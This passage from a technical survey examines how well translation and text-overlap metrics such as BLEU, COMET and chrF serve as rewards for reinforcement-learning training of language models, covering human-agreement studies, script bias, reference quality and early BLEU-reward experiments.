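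The 2025 results are less clear-cut. Lavie and colleagues' test covered 16 language pairs, most of them rated with ESA. Large language models acting as judges did best at the system level. On translations of the same source, the top three metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, all baselines not trained on human ratings. chrF counts shared character sequences, which makes it similar to BLEU. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare the vectors that a pretrained network assigns to the words of the output and the reference. All three need a reference, whereas most of the teams' main entries were QE systems.

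Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs more analysis. One possible explanation is that the test material differed from the data used to train learned metrics. COMET-22, a 2022 version of COMET and another baseline, was trained mainly on ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019. The 2025 test used longer passages, including short stories and video transcripts, and languages such as Bhojpuri and Maasai. The organisers also selected passages that are hard to translate. A learned metric has to extrapolate to such material, but chrF doesn't because it isn't trained. The choice of inputs may also have helped chrF. To save effort, raters saw only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most from each other, as measured by chrF.

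Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*, give 2025 figures for translation from English into four languages. They compare Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge that did best that year, with COMET-22 and with GEMBA, a method that prompts a language model (here Qwen3-30B) to find errors:

| Score | Measure | Czech | Chinese | Japanese | Ukrainian | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | systems | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.819 | 0.846 |
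| COMET-22 | systems | 0.685 | 0.626 | 0.526 | 0.696 | 0.633 |
| GEMBA | systems | 0.814 | 0.793 | 0.725 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | same source | 0.613 | 0.530 | 0.559 | 0.517 | 0.555 |
| COMET-22 | same source | 0.595 | 0.544 | 0.536 | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| GEMBA | same source | 0.369 | 0.353 | 0.341 | 0.346 | 0.352 |

The means here come from the four columns; for Gemini, the paper itself prints slightly higher ones, 0.851 and 0.559.

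In the system-level rows, Gemini has a large lead and COMET-22 is last, so choosing a reward from those rows would favour Gemini. On translations of the same source, that lead disappears, and COMET-22 is ahead in Chinese and Ukrainian. GEMBA is better than COMET-22 at ranking systems but far worse at ranking translations of the same source, probably because it adds up a few fixed error weights and so gives many translations exactly the same score. The tie threshold can't separate those translations because it can only add ties.

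All the same-source figures are low, partly because human ratings are noisy. Combining metrics helps only a little. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict human ratings from the scores of many metrics, and its best version reached 0.576, compared with 0.562 for COMET-22 alone. They also sorted the sources into six clusters and found that the combinations relied most on BLEU for the shortest texts, whose median length was seven tokens, and on COMET for long literary passages.

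### A bias between scripts, and when it cancels

In *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, Salvin and Hingmire (2026) studied a case where pooled and same-input agreement differ. They used 1,400 human-rated translations from English into each of Gujarati, Tamil, Malayalam, Marathi and Hindi. They rewrote the translations and references in Latin letters with a transliteration program. The words and their meaning stayed the same, so they kept the original human ratings and attributed any change in COMET-22's scores to the script.

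The average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 15.1 points for Gujarati, 14.0 for Malayalam, 7.2 for Tamil and 3.4 for Hindi, but rose by 1.0 for Marathi. One Malayalam translation that the raters considered flawless dropped from 94.4 to 56.2. Salvin and Hingmire trace the problem to the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into pieces for the network. It has few long pieces for these languages when they are written in Latin script, so it cut the same text into 15% to 78% more pieces, each carrying less information.

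COMET had two separate faults. Its scores for different scripts occupied different ranges, and it was worse at telling good translations from bad ones within a language when the text was in Latin letters instead of the original script. Its rank correlation with the human ratings fell in all five languages (from 0.629 to 0.240 in Tamil), while BLEU's changed by less than 0.07. COMET had the strongest correlation of the six metrics tested in every language in the original scripts, but chrF beat it in four of the five in Latin letters.

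For a reward, the shift is often harmless. If every output in a GRPO group is in the same language and script, the shift cancels in the advantages. Best-of-k would also pick the same output with or without the shift. With plain REINFORCE and one baseline for all languages, the shift cancels only on average over many samples, and each update becomes noisier. COMET-22's average in the original scripts is 85.7 for Gujarati and 71.8 for Hindi, so with a shared baseline of about 80, a typical Gujarati output would get a positive advantage and a typical Hindi output a negative one.

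The shift matters when a developer compares scores across languages, for instance by keeping only training examples that score above 80. It also matters if a group mixes scripts, as when a policy writes Hindi sometimes in Devanagari and sometimes in Latin letters. The shift then affects only some of the group's outputs, so it changes the advantages. Salvin and Hingmire converted the reference together with the output, while in training the reference would stay in one script, so their figures don't show how large this effect would be.

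The loss of sensitivity never cancels out, and rescaling can't repair it. Salvin and Hingmire's correction replaces each score with the value at the same rank in a shared distribution. This raised pooled agreement across languages and scripts from 0.300 to 0.399, but it didn't change the order of outputs within each language and script. Best-of-k would therefore select the same outputs with or without the correction.

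The study's correlations within a language pool many source sentences, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the scores and human ratings agree on translations of the same sentence. Salvin and Hingmire tested one version of COMET and did not collect new ratings for the converted texts. CometKiwi uses the same vocabulary of text pieces, but they did not test whether its scores shift in the same way. They also attribute 22.9% of the variance in the original-script scores to script, because Hindi and Marathi, which share the Devanagari script, score lower than the other three languages. Some of that difference may reflect translation quality, because the raters put about 43% of the Hindi and Marathi translations in the most severe error grade, compared with 13% of the others.

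### BLEU and people's choices between chat answers

Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. They measured same-input agreement, which is how often BLEU gave the higher score to the answer the user chose. Random guessing would get 50%.

They first removed conversations that the user had rated a tie, and those where the prompt or an answer was shorter than 10 words or longer than 512 tokens. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining conversations at random and dropped 100 that didn't fit any of their task categories. Chatbot Arena doesn't include correct answers, so they had several language models write references. Some models refused certain prompts, which left 889 prompts with a full set of references.

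| Score | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

For the largest model, the paper gives 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in the section that reports the test, so BLEU trailed it by either 1.4 or 3.4 points. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the test can't establish a precise ranking at the top. BLEU's nine-point lead over the length rule is much clearer. The length rule is a useful comparison because people tend to prefer longer answers, and a score could get well above 50% just by favouring them.

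Five references are not essential. BLEU with a single reference from a strong model agreed with users more than 72% of the time, although with one from a weak model it did worse than the length rule. ROUGE-L and BERTScore, each with one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with users about as often as BLEU.

BLEU can succeed here because a good answer and a good reference often share facts and formatting. In one example, the task was to judge whether a piece of financial advice was fraudulent and give the verdict as a JSON object. Both answers correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only one used JSON. The JSON answer scored 8.7 on BLEU and the other scored 2.7.

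Chang and colleagues split a larger set of 18,219 conversations into six domains, again with references from Claude. BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and code, and did poorly in mathematics and reasoning, which made up about a sixth of the set. They think this is because mathematically equal expressions can look different. If the reference has "1/2", an answer with "0.5" gets no credit for it, while a wrong answer can match most of the reference's wording. BLEU's tokenizer may also handle equations badly.

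Chang and colleagues averaged BLEU with a reward model's score, after subtracting each score's mean over all examples and dividing by its standard deviation to put the two on the same scale. Even with only one reference, the average agreed with users more often than either score alone. The two scores' errors must therefore be partly different, as one would expect, since BLEU compares an answer with a reference and the reward model scores the answer without one.

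### Why BLEU does better on chat than on translation

The chat test and WMT's same-source measure both compare outputs for one input, but the chat outputs differ more. Two chat models may give answers with different facts, formats and levels of detail, which BLEU can pick up by counting matching n-grams. Two translations of one sentence must have the same content, and when both come from strong systems, a single word may make one better than the other. BLEU often can't detect such a difference, as the reversed translation in the earlier example showed.

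Gehrmann discusses a result that supports this explanation. The translation part of the reward-model benchmark on which he tried CometKiwi is split into an easy half and a hard half, according to how far apart the human ratings of the two translations are. The language models that the benchmark's developers tested were nearly perfect on the easy half but made far more mistakes on the hard half, where the task was the same and only the gap between the ratings was smaller.

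The two tests also have different rules. Chang and colleagues removed ties, while WMT's measure counts them, and they gave BLEU up to five references instead of WMT's one. So BLEU's 74.2% on chat answers isn't directly comparable to COMET-22's 0.562 on translations.

Training on chat prompts is probably harder for BLEU than the Chatbot Arena test. The two answers in that test usually come from different models, while a GRPO group consists of samples from one policy, which are likely to be more alike. In a closer test, people would rate groups of outputs from the policy about to be trained, and the test would measure how well the score agrees with their ratings within each group. For best-of-k, it would also compare people's rating of the output the score picks with the group's average rating.

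### Outputs that the test set doesn't contain

Even that test would cover only what the policy writes before training, so high agreement there wouldn't rule out overoptimisation.

Suppose that one output in 1,000 has a fault that the score rewards, so that it beats every normal output. In a pairwise test with randomly chosen outputs, about 0.2% of the pairs would contain such an output. The fault could lower agreement by 0.2 percentage points at most, far too little to notice with 889 pairs. Best-of-k fine-tuning with k = 32 picks the faulty output whenever at least one of the 32 samples has the fault, which happens with probability

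1 − 0.999³² = 0.032.

If the policy learns to reproduce the selected outputs exactly, 3.2% of its outputs have the fault after one round. In the second round, the probability that a group contains at least one faulty output is 1 − 0.968³², or about 64%. After the third round, almost every output has the fault. The fault would spread more slowly in practice, because a real policy learns less exactly and a faulty output won't always win. In either case, the pairwise test would have given no warning.

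WMT's organisers look for such faults with challenge sets, collections of examples that researchers build to expose them. In 2025 these sets showed that current metrics can give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. Scores were also unstable on poor or unusual translations, and matched human judgements poorly in languages with little training data.

Developers can run a similar test before training by adding damaged outputs to the rated ones: copied sources, translations into the wrong language, truncated or repeated text, and correct answers with irrelevant sentences added. A score that ranks any of these above a good output in the same group needs to be fixed or supplemented with another check. The test covers only the faults developers think of, and a policy may develop others during training.

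## Choosing references, and what weak ones do to the reward

BLEU scores a text only by comparing it with the reference. Quality estimation (QE) models use no reference and rely on what they learned in training, while reference-based learned metrics use both.

In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) measured how much three learned metrics depend on the reference. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and scored each one with its own source and reference, then with only the source replaced by another sentence's, then with only the reference replaced. COMET's average score was 0.882 with the right inputs, 0.840 with the wrong source and 0.446 with the wrong reference, so the wrong reference lowered the score about ten times as much as the wrong source. The ratio was 1.5 for XCOMET-XXL, a later and larger COMET model, and 1.3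 for MetricX-24. For translations out of English, the two replacements worsened MetricX-24's scores about equally. Unreliable references are therefore probably a bigger risk with COMET than with MetricX-24, although the wrong references here were unrelated sentences, and real references usually have smaller faults.

Even a faultless reference can be too specific. In an example from Gain and colleagues, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected" doesn't specify whose proposal was rejected. Some languages force the translator to choose, and the reference then records one choice. BLEU gives a lower score to a translation that makes the other choice, although the source supports both.

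### Adding a second reference

Suppose a second translator renders the German example sentence as "the panel turned down the proposal on Monday". With several references, BLEU credits each n-gram up to the largest number of times it occurs in any one of them. The brevity penalty uses the reference whose length is closest to the output's. The smoothed scores and GRPO advantages of the four outputs become:

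| Output | BLEU, one reference | Advantage | BLEU, two references | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: near-synonym | 0.592 | +0.92 | 0.592 | +0.32 |
| B: reversed meaning | 0.592 | +0.92 | 0.592 | +0.32 |
| C: correct paraphrase | 0.273 | −0.37 | 0.803 | +1.02 |
| D: copied source | 0 | −1.47 | 0 | −1.66 |

The new reference contains all eight words of C and six of its seven word pairs. C now has the highest score, so best-of-k fine-tuning would train on it instead of choosing at random between A and B. But B still ties with A, and B's advantage is still positive. Adding references removes the penalty on paraphrase, but BLEU still doesn't measure meaning, because a longer list of correct translations doesn't show which missing word matters.

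Extra references also create a loophole, because an output can combine matches from several of them. "The committee rejected the panel turned down the proposal on Monday" is nonsense, but it scores 0.893 against the two references together, more than any of the four outputs. Against the first reference alone, it scores 0.510. A simple fix is to compute BLEU against each reference separately and keep the highest score, which lowers the nonsense sentence to 0.705 and leaves C at 0.803. A policy that starts out fluent would rarely write such a sentence, but training can make rare outputs more common.

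### References written by language models

When a language model writes the reference, BLEU's agreement with users depends on which model is used. In the Chatbot Arena test by Chang and colleagues, one reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o kept agreement above 72%. References from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, lowered it to 60.9%, below the length rule's 65.1%.

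Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model too, but its references gave only 69.5%. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, the correlation between this length mismatch and agreement with users was −0.78. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which drown out the informative ones.

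The brevity penalty probably contributes as well. If the reference is 4.5 times as long as an answer, the penalty is exp(1 − 4.5) = 0.030. An answer 10% longer gets 0.045, so its score is about 50% higher if precision is equal. At Claude's ratio of 1.6, the same extra length raises the score by only 16%. With very long references, BLEU therefore comes close to ranking answers by length.

Chang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 1,000 difficult prompts, using BLEU as the reward and changing only the references between runs. They report the average score on four chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The costs are for writing references for all 50,000 prompts in their pool.

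| Source of references | Score after training | Average reference length, tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset (Tulu 3) | 45.3 | – | none |
| Five sources together | 44.2 | – | – |
| o4-mini | 42.9 | 400 | $92.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 | 300 | $237.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 | – | run locally |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 | 400 | $23.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 | 670 | free trial version |

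The untrained model scored 34.3, so training on Gemini's references achieved almost nothing. Chang and colleagues capped outputs at 512 tokens during training, so the policy could not reach the length of an average Gemini reference. The set of five included Gemini's references and still did well. That fits how the brevity penalty works, since a very long reference doesn't affect the penalty if another is closer in length to the output.

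A reference source's agreement with users had a correlation of only 0.34 with the score of the model trained on it. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but with only five sources, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. References from Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than those from DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, but differences this small may be due to chance. A developer can use the agreement test to rule out a very poor source, but needs a small training run to choose among the others.

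The existing dataset's references did best, at no extra cost. In the pool of 50,000 prompts, people had written 45.2% of them and machines had written the rest. Using references from all five sources worked better than using any one generated source, but not better than using the dataset alone.

### Translationese

Human translators tend to keep the word order and phrasing of the source, and linguists call the resulting style translationese. If the references are in this style, BLEU gives higher scores to outputs that share it and lower scores to freer, more natural ones.

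Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested whether other references would help. Professional linguists wrote a second translation of each of the 1,997 sentences in WMT's 2019 English–German test set, and other linguists paraphrased both the existing and the new translations in German. When simply asked to paraphrase, the linguists made only minor changes. Freitag and colleagues then asked them to change as much as possible while keeping the meaning, for instance by starting the sentence at a different point.

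Raters scored each set of references from 0 to 100 for how accurately it expressed the source. Freitag and colleagues also compared BLEU's ranking of 22 translation systems with the human ranking, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| References used by BLEU | Accuracy rating | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
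| Paraphrase of WMT's own | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Best-rated of the four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |
| All four at once | – | 0.75 |

The paraphrases got lower accuracy ratings than the translations but made BLEU's ranking more reliable. Choosing the best-rated version of each sentence raised the accuracy rating to 95.3, but did not make BLEU's ranking more reliable than the paraphrase of WMT's own reference did. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters find free renderings harder to judge, so the paraphrases may be better than their ratings.

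The matching n-grams explain part of the difference. For the system that people ranked highest, the most common four-token match with standard references was ", sagte er ." (", he said."), which occurred 28 times. A translation gets such matches just by following the sentence structure of the source. With paraphrased references, the most common matches carried content, such as the place name "Wheeling, West Virginia".

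BLEU with all four references did no better than with the second translation alone. This seems to conflict with the chat test, where BLEU agreed with users more often as the number of references grew. Freitag and colleagues' two translations probably shared translationese, and the paraphrases added few matches to the many the translations already supplied. Their test also summed matches over a whole test set, where one missing paraphrase matters less than for a single output.

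The bias can change which system BLEU ranks highest. Freitag and colleagues compared three systems: one trained only on translated sentence pairs and two that also used ordinary German text to produce more natural output. People rated the first system lowest, at 84.5, compared with 86.1 and 87.8 for the other two, but BLEU with WMT's references ranked it highest, at 39.4 compared with 34.6 and 37.9. With paraphrased references, BLEU ranked the systems in the same order as people did. A policy trained with BLEU and standard references would presumably move towards the style that raters liked least.

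Paraphrased references may still make a poor reward. With them, BLEU for the best systems fell from about 44 to 15 because few long n-grams matched. A single sentence would often have no long matches, so more outputs would tie, and the remaining differences would depend on one or two chance matches. GRPO would then enlarge those differences when it divides by the standard deviation. Freitag and colleagues tested how well paraphrased references rank finished systems, so their results don't show how well the references work in training.

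### Outputs better than the reference

References can also be worse translations than the policy's own. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) compared the references in FLORES-200, a multilingual set of professionally translated sentences, with translations from GPT-4 and ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. They tested both directions between English and five other languages, and scored all the translations with two large QE models, XCOMET run without references and a version of CometKiwi.

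For translation into English, CometKiwi's average score was 85.3 for the references, 88.3 for ALMA's output and 89.2 for GPT-4's. CometKiwi scored ALMA's output above the reference in 73% of cases, and XCOMET in 60%. For translation out of English, the references had the highest average on both metrics, although GPT-4 was close behind.

How FLORES-200 was made may explain the difference between directions. Its sentences were taken from English web pages and translated into the other languages, so when a model translates into English, its source is a translation and the reference is the original. Xu and colleagues' example of a flawed reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", about the electoral council under a Haitian president. In the Chinese version, Martelly himself was selected for the council for the fifth time. GPT-4 and ALMA translated the Chinese faithfully, including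 the mistake. The English original is still an unsuitable reference for that Chinese sentence, but the example doesn't show that people translate worse than machines. No human raters checked the references, and QE models may simply prefer the style of machine translations.

Better evidence comes from WMT, where professionals mark errors in the human references as well as in the systems' outputs. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects these results. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, no reference ranked first in any of the three pairs. The reference came second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese and eighth of 15 for English–Spanish, and the two English–German references came sixth and ninth of 19.

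The share of reference segments with errors is a poor guide to whether the references are good enough. In 2023, raters found errors in 59% of the English–German reference segments, yet that reference ranked first. The 2024 English–Spanish reference had errors in only 19% of its segments but ranked eighth. A developer has to compare references with the outputs of the policy being trained, which may be much weaker than the best systems at WMT.

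### Faulty references and learned metrics

Suppose the only reference for the German sentence is wrong and reads "the committee approved the proposal on Monday". Output B, the reversed translation, then matches it exactly and scores 1 on BLEU, while A drops to 0.318. Their advantages become +1.63 and −0.22, so GRPO would teach the policy the translator's mistake. A QE model's scores would stay the same. A learned metric's scores would depend on how much the metric relies on the source when the source and the reference conflict.

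Kim and colleagues tested this sensitivity by damaging references in seven ways. They scored the same output against the clean and the damaged reference for 705 segments in each of three language pairs (English into German, Chinese and Korean). On MetricX-24's 25-point scale, scores worsened by an average of 8.1 points when the reference contained typing errors and by 9.6 when it contained untranslated pieces of the source. Both changes exceed the 5 points that a rater would deduct for a major error. Adding or removing a negation in the reference worsened the score by only 1.2 points.

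For GRPO, the size of these losses matters less than it may appear, because any loss shared by a whole group cancels in the advantages. The harm comes when an output that repeats the reference's fault loses less than a correct one. Kim and colleagues scored one output at a time, so their results don't show how often this happens. A small loss also doesn't prove that a metric is robust. The character-overlap score chrF lost only 5.3 points out of 100 when the negation changed, because most of the characters stayed the same.

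ACES, a collection of challenge sets for translation metrics, is closer to the comparison made in training. It pairs a good translation with a faulty one, and in some sets only the source shows which is better. Gain and colleagues report that the ACES paper tested 47 metrics and found that reference-based ones often failed to use the source and misjudged translations because of surface similarity to the reference.

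MetricX-24 lost only 0.8 points when Kim and colleagues replaced the reference with a translation into a third language. They count this as a failure to detect a bad reference, but it does little harm when the output is correct, because the reference still has the right meaning. A greater concern is that a metric this insensitive to the reference's language may also fail to penalize output in the wrong language.

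Kim and colleagues single out wrong names as the fault that no metric detects, but their own figures are less stark. When a name in the reference was swapped, XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24 scored the output higher in 27% and 23% of segments respectively, although both scores fell on average. The chrF score rose by an average of 43 points, which is hard to explain because replacing a name in the reference should reduce the overlap unless the output happens to contain the new name. The altered references may have differed in some other way that raised the scores, so the figures for the learned metrics also need caution.

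Natural errors seem to do less damage than these artificial ones. Kim and colleagues took 288 error-free human translations from WMT's 2024 English–German test and scored them against a second human reference. XCOMET-XXL averaged 0.961 when the second reference was also error-free and 0.910 when it was not. CometKiwi, which doesn't use the reference, fell from 0.963 to 0.895 on the same segments, so most of XCOMET's drop is probably due to harder sentences rather than faulty references.

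### When to buy, generate, multiply or drop references

A dataset's existing references are the natural starting point if they are close in length to the outputs the policy should write. For general chat prompts without references, a language model can generate them cheaply. Claude, the most expensive model Chang and colleagues listed, cost less than half a cent per prompt. The developer should choose the model partly by the length of its answers, or ask it for shorter ones.

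Buying human references makes most sense where language models write poorly and learned scores are unreliable, as in languages with little training data. There, a translator supplies information that both the policy and the metric lack. The instructions need care, because when Freitag and colleagues first asked linguists to paraphrase, the linguists changed little until they were told to change more.

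Adding references mainly helps BLEU, and it helps most when the references differ in wording and structure. A learned metric already accepts many paraphrases, so it gains less. Extra references don't protect either kind of score against a fault that all the references share.

Before training, developers can filter out some bad references by comparing a learned metric's score with that of the matching QE model. A large gap suggests a problem with the reference. In Kim and colleagues' test, the gap was larger for a damaged reference than for a clean one 85% to 88% of the time when the damage was untranslated text or a sentence from elsewhere in the document. For swapped names, XCOMET's gap did no better than chance, at 52%.

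Dropping references becomes attractive when people prefer the policy's outputs to the references in a blind comparison. BLEU gives its maximum score only to a copy of a reference, so it penalises improvements that depart from the reference's wording. A reference can still be useful if outputs closer to it tend to be better, which is more likely with a weak policy than a strong one.

Xu and colleagues kept the reference as one of three candidate translations. For each source sentence, their two QE models scored the reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's. They then trained ALMA to prefer the highest-scoring version to the lowest. The reference came first in only 17% to 27% of cases, depending on the language. If the three were equally good, it would come first about a third of the time. Four bilingual raters compared the old and new ALMA on 400 Chinese–English sentences, and the average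 rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6. The comparison covers one translation direction and doesn't isolate the effect of demoting weak references.

Without a reference, the reward also loses a check on the QE model's own errors, such as a high score for a copied source.

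## Training on n-gram overlap

An n-gram reward discourages copying the source, because a copy matches almost nothing in the reference. Whether raising BLEU or ROUGE improves the text is less clear. People who compared translations in 2016 and summaries in 2017 saw no improvement or a decline after such training. But in a 2025 experiment with chat models, BLEU did nearly as well as a learned reward model.

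### Early results in translation and summarisation

In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues found that REINFORCE never converged when it started from an untrained network. Their method, MIXER, begins with next-word training alone. It then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each text and keeps next-word training for the rest. After more passes over the data, it extends REINFORCE to the two or three words before those, and it repeats this step until REINFORCE covers the whole text.

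| Task and score | Next-word training | Network's own words as input, no reward | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English talks, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

The third column shows the earlier remedy for exposure bias. In translation, this remedy achieved about 80% of MIXER's gain, so much of the improvement may have come from training on the network's own output rather than from using BLEU as the reward. For headlines, the remedy lowered the score, and only MIXER scored higher than next-word training.

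The results also depended on which score was used as the reward. When Ranzato and colleagues trained the headline model on ROUGE-2, its BLEU fell from 8.16 to 5.80. When they trained it on BLEU, both scores rose, BLEU to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1. One likely reason is that ROUGE-2 measures only how many of the reference's word pairs an output recovers, so extra words don't lower it, whereas BLEU's precision falls with every unmatched word. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a model that answers questions about recorded speech. Training on BLEU, METEOR (another overlap metric) or a version of ROUGE gave the best result on that metric, but usually worse results on the others. Training on BLEU gave the best average.

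These experiments measured success with overlap metrics, so they don't show whether people would prefer the outputs. Google checked this with human raters in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). The paper describes a reward called GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. GLEU counts all n-grams of one to four words together and takes the smaller of precision and recall. For the German example sentence, it gives 0.591 to both the near-synonym and the reversed translation, 0.269 to the correct paraphrase and 0 to the copy. These scores are almost the same as those from smoothed BLEU.

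Google sampled 15 translations of each source sentence and subtracted their mean reward from each translation's reward, as GRPO does, but did not divide by the standard deviation. The objective also included a next-word prediction loss with a small weight. Averaged over eight models, this training raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 for English–French but barely changed it for English–German, where it went from 24.67 to 24.60.

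For the human evaluation, Google combined the eight English–French models into one system. Raters scored 500 examples from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect):

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reward training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* offers three possible explanations: too few examples, a BLEU gain too small for people to notice, and a mismatch between BLEU and translation quality. The evaluation can't distinguish between them. Google nevertheless left reward training out of its experiments on production data.

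Better search settings could also produce part of the BLEU gain from reward training. Without reward training, two adjustments to beam search raised BLEU on the English–French development set from 30.3 to 31.4. One stopped the search from favouring short outputs, and the other penalised translations that skipped parts of the source. With reward training, the same adjustments raised BLEU from 32.0 to at most 32.2. They therefore reduced the advantage of reward training from 1.7 points to 0.8. The policy had apparently learned, among other things, to translate the whole source at about the right length.

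*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) reports that a summarisation model trained only on a ROUGE reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but wrote the least readable summaries. For each of 100 news articles, five people rated each summary without knowing which model had written it. A model trained on both the reward and next-word prediction got the best ratings for readability and relevance, and its ROUGE scores were still higher than those of a model trained on next-word prediction alone. The next-word objective presumably kept the summaries fluent, since it penalises word sequences that would be unlikely in a reference.

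### The dispute over whether the reward mattered

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether BLEU rewards caused the BLEU gains. They trained a German–English system with REINFORCE on a BLEU reward, then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output. BLEU was 30.31 before REINFORCE training, 30.73 after training with the BLEU reward and 30.72 with the constant reward.

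A constant reward contains no information about quality, and its average update is zero, but it can still change the policy. Suppose the policy gives a word a probability of 0.9. Nine times out of ten, it samples that word, and REINFORCE raises the network's raw score for the word by 0.1 units. One time in ten, it samples a different word, and the raw score falls by 0.9 units. The changes cancel on average, but most single updates make the likely word slightly more likely. Translation training rarely visits the same context more than a few times, so the rare large drop often never happens. Choshen and colleagues call the result the peakiness effect, because probability becomes concentrated on words that were already likely. They suspect that this effect, rather than the reward, raised BLEU.

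They also doubted that REINFORCE could correct many mistakes. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, they gave the correct token a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start a reward of 1, and all others 0. Within 100,000 steps, the correct token reached first place only if it had started in second. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, because the policy almost never sampled it. When the reference token wasn't already first in the real translation system, it was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

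Choshen and colleagues raised a separate objection to minimum risk training, which does not maximise the expected reward exactly because it rescales the probabilities within each sample. Their counterexample has three outputs with probabilities θ, 2θ² and 1 − θ − 2θ², and rewards 1, 0 and 0.5. The expected reward is

R(θ) = 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ²,

which is highest at θ = 0.25. Minimum risk training with two samples settles at about 0.295 instead. The method does miss the maximum, but the cost here is tiny: the expected reward is 0.5605 instead of 0.5625. The proof says little about how much the error matters in a real system.

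Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test in two situations. One network had already learned from the German–English talks on which it then received rewards. The other had learned from WMT's 2015 data, so the talks were new to it. All the results are BLEU scores on the talks:

| Training | Talks already familiar | Talks new |
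|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Next-word training on the references | – | 29.38 |

Every method gained little on familiar data, so it is hard to tell a useful reward from a useless one there. On new data, BLEU rewards raised the score by up to 6.7 points, while the constant reward didn't raise it. At the learning rate used in the other runs, the constant reward made the translations worse, so the 20.35 in the table is presumably the starting model's score. At a lower learning rate, the constant reward gave an average gain of 0.09.

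These results also count against peakiness as the explanation. On new data, the constant reward raised the average probability of the most likely word by 115%, more than any other setting, without raising BLEU. Choshen and colleagues used familiar data, from the same WMT collection their network had already learned from, and their total gain was only 0.42 points. The two studies are therefore largely compatible, although they still disagree about whether a constant reward produces a small gain on familiar data.

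The middle rows of the table are relevant to GRPO. Subtracting the average reward, which lets REINFORCE also push the policy away from poor outputs, added almost two points on new data. Minimum risk training, which compares five samples for the same source, added another 2.5 points, although it also had more samples to learn from.

Adding the reference to the samples could help a policy learn a good output that it never samples itself. Choshen and colleagues mention this option but warn that it can destabilise training when the reference is unlike anything the policy would write. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* reports that adding the reference to the GRPO group improved speech translation, which the base model had already been trained on, but worsened question answering, which was new to it.

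Training directly on the references gave the highest BLEU in the table, and minimum risk training achieved about three quarters of that gain. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU to simulate human ratings, to model situations where ratings exist but references don't. But a developer who can compute BLEU has the references and could train on them. A BLEU reward is therefore worth using only if it beats next-word training on the same references.

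### BLEU as the reward for chat models

In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Chang and colleagues argued for using BLEU as a reward. Their method, BLEUBERI, starts with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, that have reference answers. The base model answers each prompt, and the 5,000 prompts whose answers have the lowest BLEU become the training set. GRPO then makes one pass over these prompts in 1,250 steps, with four prompts per step and eight answers per prompt.

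They compared BLEU with a reward model of 8 billion parameters, with random numbers between 0 and 1 as the reward, and with supervised training, meaning next-word training on the references. They did this for two sizes of Qwen2.5 and for Llama 3.1 8B, which first had a supervised pass over the whole pool because it could barely handle chat prompts. The scores are averages over the same four chat benchmarks as in the test of reference sources:

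| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
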